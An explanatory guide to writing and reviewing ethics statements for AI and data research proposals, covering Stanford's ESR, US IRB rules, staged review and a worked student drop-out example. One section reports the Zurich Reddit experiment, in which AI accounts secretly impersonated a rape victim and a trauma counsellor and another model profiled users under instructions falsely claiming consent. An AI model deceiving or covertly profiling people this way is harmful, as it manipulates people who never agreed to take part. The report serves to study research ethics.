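# Ethics statements in AI and data research proposals: how they are written and reviewed

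## What an ethics statement is and why funders ask for one

An ethics statement is the part of a research proposal where researchers name the harms their project could cause and commit to steps in response. Some funders and universities require one for research in artificial intelligence (AI) or with large datasets, and they read it before releasing any money. They are mostly interested in harms to people outside the project, such as patients whose hospital later buys software built on the research, or office workers whose employer turns a health sensor into a surveillance tool.

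A statement can be short. Suppose a team wants to train a model on old student records so that it predicts which first-year students will drop out. For one of the risks, the team might write:

> We mean our model to show who needs help, but colleges could use it to turn away applicants from poor families. Researchers who build models for public decisions should test them on the groups most likely to lose out, and publish the results. We will report the model's error rates for low-income students separately in our paper, and we will license it only for advising students who have already enrolled.

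The order follows Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a guide for applicants, which puts the harm first, then a principle that others in the field could adopt, then what this team will do. A mitigation is a step that makes a named harm less likely or less severe. It becomes a commitment when the team states it specifically enough that someone could later check it. Here, anyone could check by looking for the error rates in the paper.

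The guide belongs to the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a Stanford scheme that began in 2020. Researchers receive money from participating grant programmes only after a faculty panel from several disciplines has worked through their statement with them (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, *Ethics and Society Review*, 2021).

Universities have had research ethics committees for half a century. These committees protect the people whom researchers study, and US rules largely limit them to that task.

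### Institutional ethics boards

An institutional ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), and much of Europe calls it a research ethics committee. The boards grew out of abuses such as Nazi doctors' experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men to observe how untreated syphilis progressed.

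The US government wrote its guidelines for research on human subjects into federal regulations in 1974, and a law passed that July created a national commission to work out the principles behind them. The commission published the Belmont Report on April 18, 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services still hosts the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and that those less able to decide get protection. Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and to secure as much benefit as possible. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who enjoys the results. Review boards already existed by then, so the report supplied the reasons for a system already in use, and the department hoped board members would read it.

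The binding text is the Common Rule, which federal agencies share and apply to research they conduct or support. The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* shows that the rule's definition of a human subject dates from January 1981 and that the agencies kept it when they adopted the common policy in June 1991. They revised the rule in 2017, and most of the revision took effect in January 2019. The current wording is in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A review board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend approval.

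Nearly all of the board's criteria for approving research concern the subjects. The board must find that researchers have kept risks to subjects low, that those risks are reasonable given the benefits, and that researchers choose subjects fairly. It also checks consent and, where relevant, privacy.

### The clause on "possible long-range effects"

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of Title 45, an IRB weighing a study's risks against its benefits "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" from the study, such as a change in public policy, as among the research risks it is responsible for reviewing. The Justice Department's copy of the rule, eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, contains the same sentence.

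The exclusion covers the effects of applying what researchers learn. A board can still consider harm from the study itself, such as a leak of participants' records, but it should not consider what an insurer might do with the finished model.

The exclusion of long-range effects also applies only to risks. The same passage has the board weigh "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result". Elisa Hurley, writing as head of an American association of research ethics professionals, objected in PRIMR's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022) that the promise of new knowledge counts in a study's favour, while careless or malicious use of that knowledge does not count against it. One reader of PRIMR's follow-up post argued that if a study will foreseeably result in people losing benefits or going to prison, the "importance" of the knowledge is negative and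 a board may subtract it. The wording seems to allow this.

Few boards appear to take that route. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on human research, expected in its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that most IRBs would read the clause as ruling out protection against harms to groups, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. Stanford's guide goes further and tells applicants that the rule has "prohibited" boards from considering risks to society. That slightly overstates the rule, whose drafters wrote "should not" here, although they opened the same section with what a board "shall" determine. In practice the difference hardly matters, because boards treat the clause as a ban.

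The clause binds only boards, though, so it does not stop a university or funder from independently asking about effects on society. Under section 46.112, university officials may review a study that the board has approved and turn it down, but they may not approve one that the board has rejected.

There are reasons to keep boards out of this. Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, writing in *Science* in July 2024, say the clause's stated purpose is to prevent remote risks from blocking useful research, and that it may also stop promised benefits to society from outweighing harm to participants. The reader who proposed the solution also recalled a meeting at which it became clear that some IRB staff would count research supporting gun control as harmful. A committee with such views could do a good deal of damage if it had a veto.

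Still, the clause is narrower than the Belmont Report, which says that the risks of research may fall on "society at large". It is also unusual. Rothstein and colleagues compared the rules for biomedical research in 22 countries and found that eight require ethics committees to consider effects on society, 13 permit it, and only the United States forbids it. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because in most of those countries nobody knows how often committees consider these effects or whether any study changes as a result.

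### Research without a human subject

The clause limits what a board may weigh when it reviews a project, but much AI and data research never reaches a board. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using identifiable private information about them. A team that invents a faster training method and tests it on a standard image dataset may have no human subjects.

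Data about people often falls outside review too. The rule exempts the reuse of identifiable information if it is publicly available. It also exempts reuse if the researchers record the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is, and don't contact the people or try to identify them. Social media posts can qualify for the first exemption, and medical records without names can qualify for the second.

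SACHRP concluded that these exemptions could cover much AI research, though regulators had written them before anyone worked with data on this scale. The committee called such research "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". Removing names protects people less than it once did, because researchers can now combine datasets to identify them. SACHRP also thought that the few AI studies needing review would probably count as minimal risk and qualify for a waiver of consent. Hurley adds that companies collect and hold much of the data, often where the rules don't apply.

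Closing the exemptions would mainly help the people in the datasets, but the worst harm in AI tends to come when someone uses the finished tool. Hurley's example is a program that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. Its designers used past health care spending as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so had spent less, which led the program to underestimate their need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the fault in 2019. A board checking the training data would have asked about the privacy of the records but would have had little reason to ask whether spending was a good measure of need.

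Projects that do go through a board can have the same blind spot. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, a bioethicist and one of the ESR's founders, describes a team building wearable robotic devices. The team had thought carefully about every danger to the volunteers in its laboratory but had not considered the privacy problems that would arise when people wore the devices in daily life.

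### Why the grant is the moment to ask

SACHRP recommended that the health department weigh harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund, rather than asking boards to take all this on. The ESR's founders had already reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Computing has no licensing body like those of medicine or law and no widely used ethical review, but its researchers do apply for grants. The ESR first covered grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). In HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist and co-founder of the ESR, calls the application for internal funding the "one point of leverage".

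One reason to ask for an ethics statement at the proposal stage is that the team can still change its plans. It can decide to recruit more low-income participants, for example, or to keep a sensor's data on the wearer's own device. Such changes are easy to make in a proposal but hard to make once the system exists. By the time a paper is published, the team has collected the data and other people may be building on the method.

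Requiring ethics statements for funding also broadens who takes part, because nearly every academic project needs money, including projects that never go to an IRB. A voluntary ethics consultation would mostly attract researchers who already worry about ethics, while those with the least practice in thinking about harm would stay away. In evidence to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the ESR's team said that making ethics review a condition of funding removes this self-selection (Stanford HAI, 2024).

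A funder's requirement for an ethics statement does not apply to companies that pay for their own research, or to academics whose funders do not ask for one. Early review also has a drawback, because a design is easiest to change when the team knows least about what the project will produce. And applicants who want a grant have an incentive to make their risks sound manageable.

Some researchers will also see a threat to academic freedom. Hurley takes this worry seriously but replies that public money comes with an expectation of public good, so it is fair to ask scientists to think about the uses of their work. Margaret Levi, a political scientist and another ESR founder, says that the panel raises questions and leaves the decisions to the researcher. That description is somewhat generous, since the money is held back until the process is over, though the panel's purpose is to improve projects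 and it does not expect to remove every risk.

### Documents that resemble an ethics statement

Applicants may have to write several documents that sound alike. A data management plan explains how the team will store, document, protect and share its data. A project can have a flawless plan and still produce a harmful tool, because the plan covers only the data.

The "broader impacts" section of an American NSF proposal concerns society, but the NSF mainly asks applicants what good their research could do. The ESR's team suggested that the NSF add a question about harm. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, found the same emphasis among research funders generally, and noted that applicants are free to mention harms but have little incentive to when the criteria are worded around public benefit.

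Some AI conferences have asked authors to include an impact statement in the finished paper. It is supposed to cover harms as well as benefits, which makes it closer in content to an ethics statement. However, because the research is already finished, a reviewer can ask for a franker paragraph or the removal of a dataset, but not for a different study.

An ethics statement is most easily confused with an application to an institutional ethics board, and Stanford tells its applicants to keep the two separate. The board application includes participants' privacy, pay and physical safety, while the ethics statement includes the privacy and wages of people who live with the technology afterwards.

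### Where the requirement came from

Funders had tried versions of this before Stanford did. A British research council once had nanoscience applicants list their project's risks in a register. Every proposal to Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme from 2014 to 2020, included an ethics self-assessment, which at that time was a checklist that applicants filled in, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

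The closest model for Stanford University's ESR was Microsoft's research ethics programme. *Ethics & Society Review*, the ESR's web page, notes that Microsoft's programme had broadened the term "human subjects" to include risks to society. Bernstein traces the ESR to an email about a rejected grant, in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. A pilot followed in spring 2020. By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, for over $67 million of AI research.

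## Working out which review a project needs

An AI project may need all, some or none of four reviews: an institutional ethics board, a university privacy office, a funder's own ethics check and an ethics panel. Each review covers different problems, so approval in one does not count in another. The team has to work out for itself which reviews apply, and it should do this while writing the proposal because the answer affects the timetable.

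### Four questions, in order

1. Does the project study people, or use information that could identify them? The institutional ethics board or its staff usually decide, and the team needs their decision before it collects or analyses any data.
2. Does data protection law apply? The university's privacy office or data protection officer can answer this, preferably before the board meets.
3. Does the funder run its own ethics check? The call for proposals normally contains the answer, so the team can find out before it starts writing.
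4. Could harm arise after the results leave the lab? The team answers this one itself, in its ethics statement. If the funder or university has an ethics panel, the panel examines that answer before the money arrives.

The question about people comes first partly because boards take time. At the University of Zurich, the ethics committee of the arts and social sciences faculty meets about every two months and wants applications two weeks ahead, according to its guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). The committee will not register a study that has already begun collecting data, so a team that misses one deadline can lose two months.

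The reviews often happen in a different order from the questions. Funders want the ethics statement with the proposal, whereas board approval can usually wait until the work is about to start. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's current research programme, must complete an ethics self-assessment to be eligible. They do not need their approvals when they apply, but they cannot start the sensitive part of the project without them, according to *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, a guide for staff at the Technical University of Denmark. At Stanford, the funding programme judges scientific merit first and sends the ESR panel only the proposals it wants to fund, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe in *ESR* (2021). The panel may therefore see a project before the board does, and the team may have to include the panel's changes in its board application.

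Universities also differ over who decides whether a project studies people. At most American universities, the researcher fills in a short form and the board's staff decide. At the University of Zurich, the person responsible for the study answers the 13 questions in a self-assessment, the *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), and then decides whether to apply for review. This is quicker, but the person deciding is also the one with the most reason not to apply.

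Data protection is a separate matter because many ethics boards do not handle it. The University of Zurich's committee asks how a team will store and delete its data, but the university's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) refers applicants with questions about data security to the data protection office. At Utrecht University, privacy staff check longer applications from the humanities faculty before the ethics committee sees them.

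The two groups also use the word "consent" differently. To an ethics committee, it means that someone has agreed to take part in a study. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it is one of several legal grounds for processing personal data, and universities can often rely on the public interest instead. A university can therefore have a lawful basis for analysing student records and still owe the students an explanation. Utrecht University's humanities faculty removed the term "informed consent" from its ethics regulations in September 2025 to avoid confusion between the two meanings, according to the university's *Faculty Ethics Assessment Committee* page.

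### The student drop-out project

Suppose the team behind the drop-out model in the earlier sample statement trains it on 40,000 student records, then messages the students the model flags and offers them tutoring or a meeting with an adviser.

The training alone might need little review. If the registrar removes the names first, an American board could treat the work as exempt. But the team loses that exemption once it identifies and messages students, because the project then counts as research on people, and the team must apply to the board. The GDPR also applies in Europe, as does a federal law on student records in the United States. Suppose the team is also applying to a programme with an ethics panel like Stanford's, so it must write an ethics statement.

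The first of the risks that fall to the board concerns consent. Some students may not want a computer to score them, and some may worry that refusing will count against them, especially if a member of the team also marks their work. Under Zurich's checklist, when researchers grade or employ the participants, refusing must have no bad consequences and there should be a reasonable alternative to taking part.

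The board also reviews data security, together with the privacy office. To send the messages, the team needs a key that links each code in the dataset to a name. Under Zurich's guide for applicants, the team limits access to the key to as few trusted people as possible, keeps it in a password-protected file on a password-protected computer, and destroys it once nobody needs it. Participants can ask the team to delete their data only until the key is destroyed, because after that nobody can tell which records are theirs.

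The messages could also do harm. A student who learns that a model predicts she will fail may become discouraged and leave sooner. That harm would happen during the study, so the board should ask how the team will word the messages and what it will do if they backfire.

The panel reviews the risks that arise when someone else gets hold of the model. Other colleges could use it to turn away applicants, as the sample statement warns, or a lender could use the scores to refuse student loans, and neither use would involve anyone in the study.

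| | Institutional ethics board | Ethics panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who could come to harm | The people whom the researchers study | People who live with the results, most of whom never took part |
| When | During the study | Afterwards, for example when a company sells the tool |
| What leads to a review | Research on people or on identifiable private information | An application to a programme that requires an ethics statement |
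| When reviewers decide | Before the team starts work with participants or their data | Usually after merit review and before the funder releases the money |
| What reviewers can do | In the United States, approve the study, require changes or refuse it; elsewhere, sometimes only advise | At Stanford, ask for commitments and make a recommendation to the funder, which has the last word |
| Risks in the drop-out project | Consent, the security of 40,000 records, the effect of the messages | Other colleges denying places, lenders denying loans |

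The two columns in Stanford University's guide for applicants separate risks by timing, which settles most cases, but some risks belong in both. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues give the example of an AI system for keeping students enrolled that learns to concentrate on those who are easiest to keep and neglects those most at risk. If this happens in the drop-out project, the students in most need get no message during the study, which is a matter for the board. If a hundred colleges later adopt the model, the neglect becomes a matter for the panel. It makes sense to describe the effect on participants in the board application and the effect of wider use in the ethics statement, even though both have the same cause.

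### How boards classify AI projects

An American board can decide that an AI project is "not human subjects research", which ends the board's involvement. It can also find the project exempt, meaning that the project involves people but falls into a category that the Common Rule frees from most requirements. Otherwise, one or two experienced members give low-risk studies an "expedited" review, and the full board reviews the rest.

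Much AI work is judged to fall outside review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford's exclude projects that study an algorithm rather than human behaviour. That reading of the Common Rule is defensible, but the result depends heavily on how a team describes its work. The same dataset could be used in a project described as testing a new method for predicting rare events, which is about an algorithm, or in one described as studying why students leave, which is about people.

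Scraped public data is usually exempt from review too, under the exemption for public information, but users do not always agree that researchers should be free to study what they post. *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, published by Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, describes a research team that had ethical approval for its paper but retracted it after complaints and apologised for distressing the community it had studied. The article also cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of papers using data from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. This suggests that few Reddit researchers consult a board, though some may have done so without reporting it.

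When a board does review an AI project, its members may not know what to look for. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, report that members of research ethics committees in Europe and elsewhere doubt their own ability to judge such projects. They warn that reviewers who misunderstand the technology can overstate an ethical problem as easily as understate it. They also think a single review in advance is often inadequate for AI, because many problems appear only once a team has started building and testing.

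### Reviewing an AI study in stages

*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a three-stage framework for reviewing the same project several times, more strictly as it gets closer to affecting people.

Before any stage begins, the team writes down what the system is for, who will use it, in what setting, and which decisions nobody may base on it. One of the worked examples, similar to the drop-out project, is a model that gives academic advisers an early warning about struggling undergraduates. Staff may not enter its scores in official student records or use them for enrolment decisions, grade appeals or discipline. Students can decline the offer of help.

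In Stage 1 the model learns from existing data, and nobody sees or acts on its outputs. For the drop-out team this means training on the 40,000 old records. The board looks at where the data came from, whether it represents the students the model is meant to serve, and whether the science is sound. Eto and colleagues consider privacy protection necessary but not sufficient at this stage. They also want boards to watch what researchers claim, because finding patterns in past records does not show that a model helps anyone give advice.

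In Stage 2, people test the model, but its outputs have no consequences for anyone. Advisers might rate whether scores for past or invented students make sense. The board checks the model's accuracy, including how it differs between groups of students. The board's approval letter lists the controls that keep the scores out of real decisions. The key judgement is whether the outputs influence how anyone is treated, because if they do, the study is in Stage 3.

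In Stage 3 people act on the outputs, so sending the first message to a flagged student would move the project into this stage. Eto and colleagues want four safeguards. People must be able to override or contest the model's output, and participants should normally know that AI is involved. The team also needs a plan for switching the system off and a monitoring plan that names the measures it will track, the person responsible and the results that would stop the study.

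The drop-out team's original plan went straight from training to messaging. Under this framework, the team would have to add a trial with advisers and get the board's approval before moving to each new stage. This takes longer, but the advisers might notice, for example, that the model flags every student who took a term off to have a baby, and the team could fix this before anyone received a message.

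It is harder to say whether the framework improves reviews. Eto and colleagues presented it to more than 28 institutions and conferences between October 2024 and November 2025, and they report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, including the University of Washington. Their evidence is mostly feedback from audiences, who worked through invented cases and said they felt more confident. This feedback records opinions and does not show whether decisions changed or participants were safer. Eto and colleagues make the same criticism of the evaluation of an earlier set of AI questions for boards, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs had piloted.

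The board's authority also ends with the research. When a tool goes into ordinary use, Eto and colleagues assign responsibility to whoever governs it in the institution that deploys it. A limit such as "not for enrolment decisions" binds the team during its study, but it would not bind another college that later bought the model. The team has to address later use by others in its ethics statement, as the sample statement does with its licence.

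### Coverage varies by country

The advice to start with the institutional board applies only where a board has authority over the project. In some countries the official system mainly covers health research. Denmark's ethics committees concentrate on health, so the Technical University of Denmark handles data management and AI through its rules on good scientific conduct and data protection law. Some AI projects there still need a committee's approval. A Danish team predicting drop-out from enrolment records would probably not need it, but if the team applied for Horizon Europe funding, it would have to complete an ethics self-assessment that covers AI and personal data.

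In Switzerland, too, the requirement depends on whether research concerns health. A cantonal ethics committee must approve research on human disease or on the structure and function of the body. The law does not require ethics review for other research, according to the University of Zurich's *Research involving Human Beings*, but researchers can ask their faculty's committee for an opinion if a funder or publisher wants one, or to improve the study. Zurich's guide for applicants says that for a considerable share of the faculty's research, the committee cannot be certain which body is responsible. A study's purpose usually matters more than its methods. If the drop-out team measured students' heart rates to see how stressed they were by exams, the faculty committee might be enough, but if the team wanted to learn how depression develops, it would need the cantonal committee's approval.

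Some universities give their boards a wider remit. The University of Lucerne's *Ethics Board* can review research in social networks and research that uses students' data. In Germany, ZEVEDI's *Zur forschungsethischen Begutachtung von KI-Forschungsprojekten* (2025), a handbook for university ethics committees, describes review as customary where researchers expect a troubling use of their results. German committees that follow it would consider some harms that American boards must leave aside under the Common Rule. A German team building a drop-out model might therefore have to mention in its application the risk that other colleges will misuse the model.

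### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They did not tell the members, the volunteer moderators or the company. The moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025. They said the AI accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Another AI model read members' past posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Its instructions, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

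An ethics committee had seen the plan a year earlier. A university spokeswoman confirmed to the *Washington Post* (Ho, 2025) that the arts and social sciences committee had reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies and the only one that used bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

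The researchers went ahead without telling the participants and broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They apologised to the moderators for this but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. They also said they had read every comment before posting to make sure it was not harmful.

The committee had no power to stop the researchers. The university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding", and that the researchers are responsible for their own project. This fits Swiss law, since a study of political persuasion is not health research. Under its rules, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the committee reviews projects at the project leader's request and gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with conditions, or a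 negative opinion. The university's statements do not make clear whether the committee attached its advice as conditions.

The lead researcher left the university in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards. On that basis, the university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible and that none of its staff or students had worked on the study while it was running. This is hard to reconcile with its first response. According to the moderators, the faculty's ethics commission had given the principal investigator a formal warning, called the risks to participants minimal, and declined to block publication because it considered the findings too important. Within days of the disclosure, the researchers decided not to publish, and Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands against them and the university.

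After the Reddit affair, the committee promised a stricter review process and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms. The university also promised to investigate the affair and its own assessment process. The faculty's checklist for spring 2026 includes a question about whether a study fits the norms of the platform or community where researchers find participants. According to its notes, researchers often need to work with community representatives and should weigh and justify any departure from local rules. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022) had no such question, although the committee may have added it before the Reddit affair. The 2026 checklist is less strict in one respect, because it only recommends that researchers who answer yes to any of the main questions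 apply to the committee, which was mandatory in 2022.

The committee had identified the two things that later caused the most anger, the secrecy and the broken rules, long before anyone on Reddit knew about the study. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said a committee should ask whether the risk is no greater than in daily life, whether researchers could answer the question any other way, and whether the knowledge is worth waiving consent. Participants should afterwards learn what happened and have the chance to withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as researchers would ask a school before working in it. Some dangers are harder to see from a proposal, and Hurst said she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a trauma therapist.

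The study looks weak on alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on the forum's members. Old posts cannot show how the people who wrote them would have reacted to a new argument, so the Zurich team could have argued that it needed a live test. But it could still have asked the moderators, who say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

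Because the project relied on this one committee, nobody who saw the problems could act on them. A privacy office might have objected to the profiling, which later worried the canton's data protection commissioner, and a funder with an ethics panel could have withheld the money until the team changed its plan. This does not prove that every project needs more reviewers. Most of the harm happened during the study, which institutional boards oversee, so one committee with the power to refuse might have been enough.

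A team can protect itself by asking its board whether the advice is binding and by going back to the board whenever the design changes. Zurich already tells applicants to go back if a change would turn any of their checklist answers to yes or maybe. However, the committee accepts applications only if at least one applicant belongs to the faculty. If the university's account is right, nobody left on the team could have gone back by the time the experiment began.

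## Writing the statement

Stanford applicants attach their ethics statement to the grant proposal, and the ESR panel reads the two together. The university suggests starting with no more than one page, which need not cover everything because the panel can ask for more. A page has room for perhaps three risks if the team also explains what it will do about each, so the team has to choose carefully.

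### Description, principle and design

For each risk, the sample statement on student drop-out gives a description, then a principle, then the research design that puts the principle into practice, which is the order Stanford recommends.

The description of a possible harm should name who would cause it and how. For example, "A college could score applicants with our model and reject those likely to leave" gives a panel something specific to discuss, while "Our model may raise fairness concerns" does not.

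A team loses control of its methods when it publishes them, so its proposal can include a principle for the whole field. The licence in the sample statement would bind the colleges that signed it, but not a company that read the paper and built its own version. Such a company is more likely to adopt a safeguard if the whole field treats it as normal. For drop-out models, the principle might be that researchers should use only information that colleges collect after students enrol.

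In this project, the principle applies to the design of the model. The drop-out team could train the model on first-term attendance and coursework marks and leave out the application file. Another college could not then use it on applicants, who have no attendance record yet. This protects applicants better than the licence does, because it works even if nobody enforces it. The team should admit the drawback in the statement, which is that the model cannot warn advisers about anyone until some way into the first term.

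Some teams state a principle without saying how they will apply it. Bernstein and colleagues describe a group that applied for a large grant to build AI tutors and wrote that its tools would "force-multiply teachers". The panel asked what would make the system more useful alongside a teacher than in place of one. The team then committed to building tutors designed for use with a teacher in the room. Stanford HAI (2024) describes an invented case in medicine, where a team promises that its decision tool will follow the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" doctors' judgement. A panel would probably want to know how, and the team could answer, for example, that the software will ask for the doctor's diagnosis before it shows its own.

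### Why naming a risk was not enough

In the ESR's early rounds, researchers often named a possible harm and then argued that it was unlikely. This was natural in a funding application, but it did nothing to reduce the harm. The ESR responded by requiring applicants to name strategies for reducing each harm and show how they would carry them out.

The layout also changed. The form in Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* (2020) put the risks in one part and the principles and design decisions in another. An applicant could describe five risks and respond to only two, and a busy reader might not notice. The later form puts the principle and design for each risk directly below it, so a missing response is obvious.

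Likelihood still matters, because the panel weighs risks against benefits. One team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and other remote sensing data for sustainability research. It acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance but argued that such states could already collect the data they needed. The panel replied that naming malicious use "does not carry teeth" and that the team was assuming such users would prefer other datasets, but it did not ask for a response. The team had also promised to test its models worldwide, with a focus on Africa because similar models concentrate on America, but this addressed uneven performance, not surveillance. The panel therefore accepted the surveillance risk on the basis of little more than the team's argument and its promise to work only on sustainability.

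A team developing a stress sensor for workplaces wrote in its statement that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use the sensor, and promised to take users' privacy and control seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The researchers explained how they would protect the data but did not address what an employer might do with a commercial version. They eventually committed to explaining the sensor's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. Anyone can check that they do so by reading the papers, but the commitment would not stop an employer from buying a sensor without those protections. The panel considered it appropriate to the level of risk.

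### Finding the risks

Researchers can find it hard to argue against their own projects. An engineer who had been through the ESR said it was very difficult to "poke holes in your own story", and others asked for examples and more specific questions. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes similar requests from 13 medical AI developers at five American institutions, who had mostly learned about ethics from papers, journal reviewers and colleagues, and wanted checklists and real cases to work through. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' contacts. Stanford added a list of common risks to its instructions after the first year, although the ESR's organisers suspected that many of those asking for more material had not read the existing instructions.

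Researchers can start by considering harm at three levels: society as a whole, groups within it, and the rest of the world. For the drop-out project, the harm to society might be that colleges come to trust the scores and employ fewer advisers who know their students. The groups at risk include first-generation students, whose parents did not go to university, if the model is worse at detecting when they are in trouble. In another country, a ministry with too few university places might use the published method to decide who gets one. Teams easily forget the last level because the people affected live under institutions that the researchers have never dealt with.

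The next question is which of the planned safeguards would survive if a company outside the team's control copied the work. In the drop-out project, the licence and any training for advisers would be lost, but the published error rates would remain, as would the code for calculating them if the team releases it.

Stanford HAI also recommends considering where people will use a technology, because the same tool can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. When one ESR team proposed an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers, the worries included insurers using it to refuse claims and existing racial and economic disparities in treatment carrying over into the model, neither of which is obvious from the technology alone. The drop-out team could list everyone who might see a student's score, such as an adviser, dean, parent or lender, and ask what each would be tempted to do with it.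 The ESR's newer template also prompts teams to consider whose interests the project leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions.

Thinking of possible misuses need not take long. One engineer told the ESR's interviewers that the team had set aside two hours to think of bad uses for its technology, partly to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel.

Researchers outside Stanford can use Data Hazards, a free set of warning labels modelled on chemical hazard symbols. Each label covers a type of risk, such as misuse or algorithmic bias, and comes with examples and safety precautions. *Data hazards in synthetic biology* warns that labels without safeguards could do more harm than good, which is much the same reason the ESR stopped accepting statements that list risks without responses.

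### Four common risks

After working with more than 70 proposals, the ESR listed the four kinds of risk that applicants and panellists raised most often. The last column of the table applies them to the drop-out project.

| Risk | Stanford's example | Stanford's example of a commitment | The drop-out project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness: the data, participants or intended users leave some people out | Data for a wellbeing sensor include too few people on low incomes | Recruit people on low incomes for both training and evaluation | The records come from one university with few part-time students |
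| Diverse design and deployment: the people affected have no say | An algorithm for fairer school choice ignores families whom earlier systems disadvantaged | Add a lead researcher who knows these groups' experience of education, and involve their members in the design | No student or adviser helps to decide what happens after a flag |
| Dual use: someone adopts the technology for harmful ends | Governments or employers use sensing for surveillance | Keep all data on the user's device, and argue for this approach in papers and talks | A college rejects applicants, or a lender refuses loans |
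| Harms to subgroups: success itself hurts some people | Teachers lose their jobs to better education software | Design the software so that it needs a teacher's input and oversight | Colleges dismiss advisers because the model seems to do their work |

Representativeness is easy to confuse with harm to subgroups. Unrepresentative data cause harm when a tool works badly for some people, and better data may fix the problem. The advisers in the last row would lose their jobs because the tool works well, so collecting more records would not help them.

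Stanford's examples are good starting points, but some are too vague to count as commitments. A team could keep a promise to hold discussions with disadvantaged groups by holding a single meeting and changing nothing. The drop-out team could instead promise to pay eight first-generation students to review the model's uses twice before release, and to list in the final paper what the students asked for and what the team did about it.

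The list also has no category for ordinary mistakes, such as an adviser reading a 40% risk of leaving as a certainty, though Stanford HAI now counts such errors among the common risks. Not every project needs an entry in every row. One social scientist who had used the ESR liked the idea of more structure but worried that statements would become "template-y".

### Turning a promise about fairness into numbers

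A team worried about first-generation students might write this:

> We take fairness seriously and will make sure that our model works well for students from all backgrounds.

Nobody could show that the team had broken this promise, because "works well" is undefined. The team needs to define it, and can do so before it has a model by testing possible definitions on invented figures.

Suppose the finished model scores 40,000 students, of whom 3,200 will leave. It flags 4,000 and is right about 1,600 of them. The other 2,400 flagged students would have stayed.

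| | First-generation students | Other students | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will leave | 1,200 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Will leave, and the model flags them | 420 | 1,180 | 1,600 |
| Will leave, and the model misses them | 780 | 820 | 1,600 |
| Share of leavers whom the model finds | 35% | 59% | 50% |

Overall accuracy would hide the problem. The model flags 2,400 students unnecessarily and misses 1,600, so it is right about 90% of them. A model that never flagged anybody would be right about 92%.

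A more careful team might check whether a flag is equally reliable for both groups. Suppose the model flags 1,050 first-generation students and 2,950 others, and 420 of the first group and 1,180 of the second go on to leave. The flags are correct 40% of the time in each group, so the model is fair by this measure. But it flags only 35% of the first-generation students who will leave, compared with 59% of the others who will leave.

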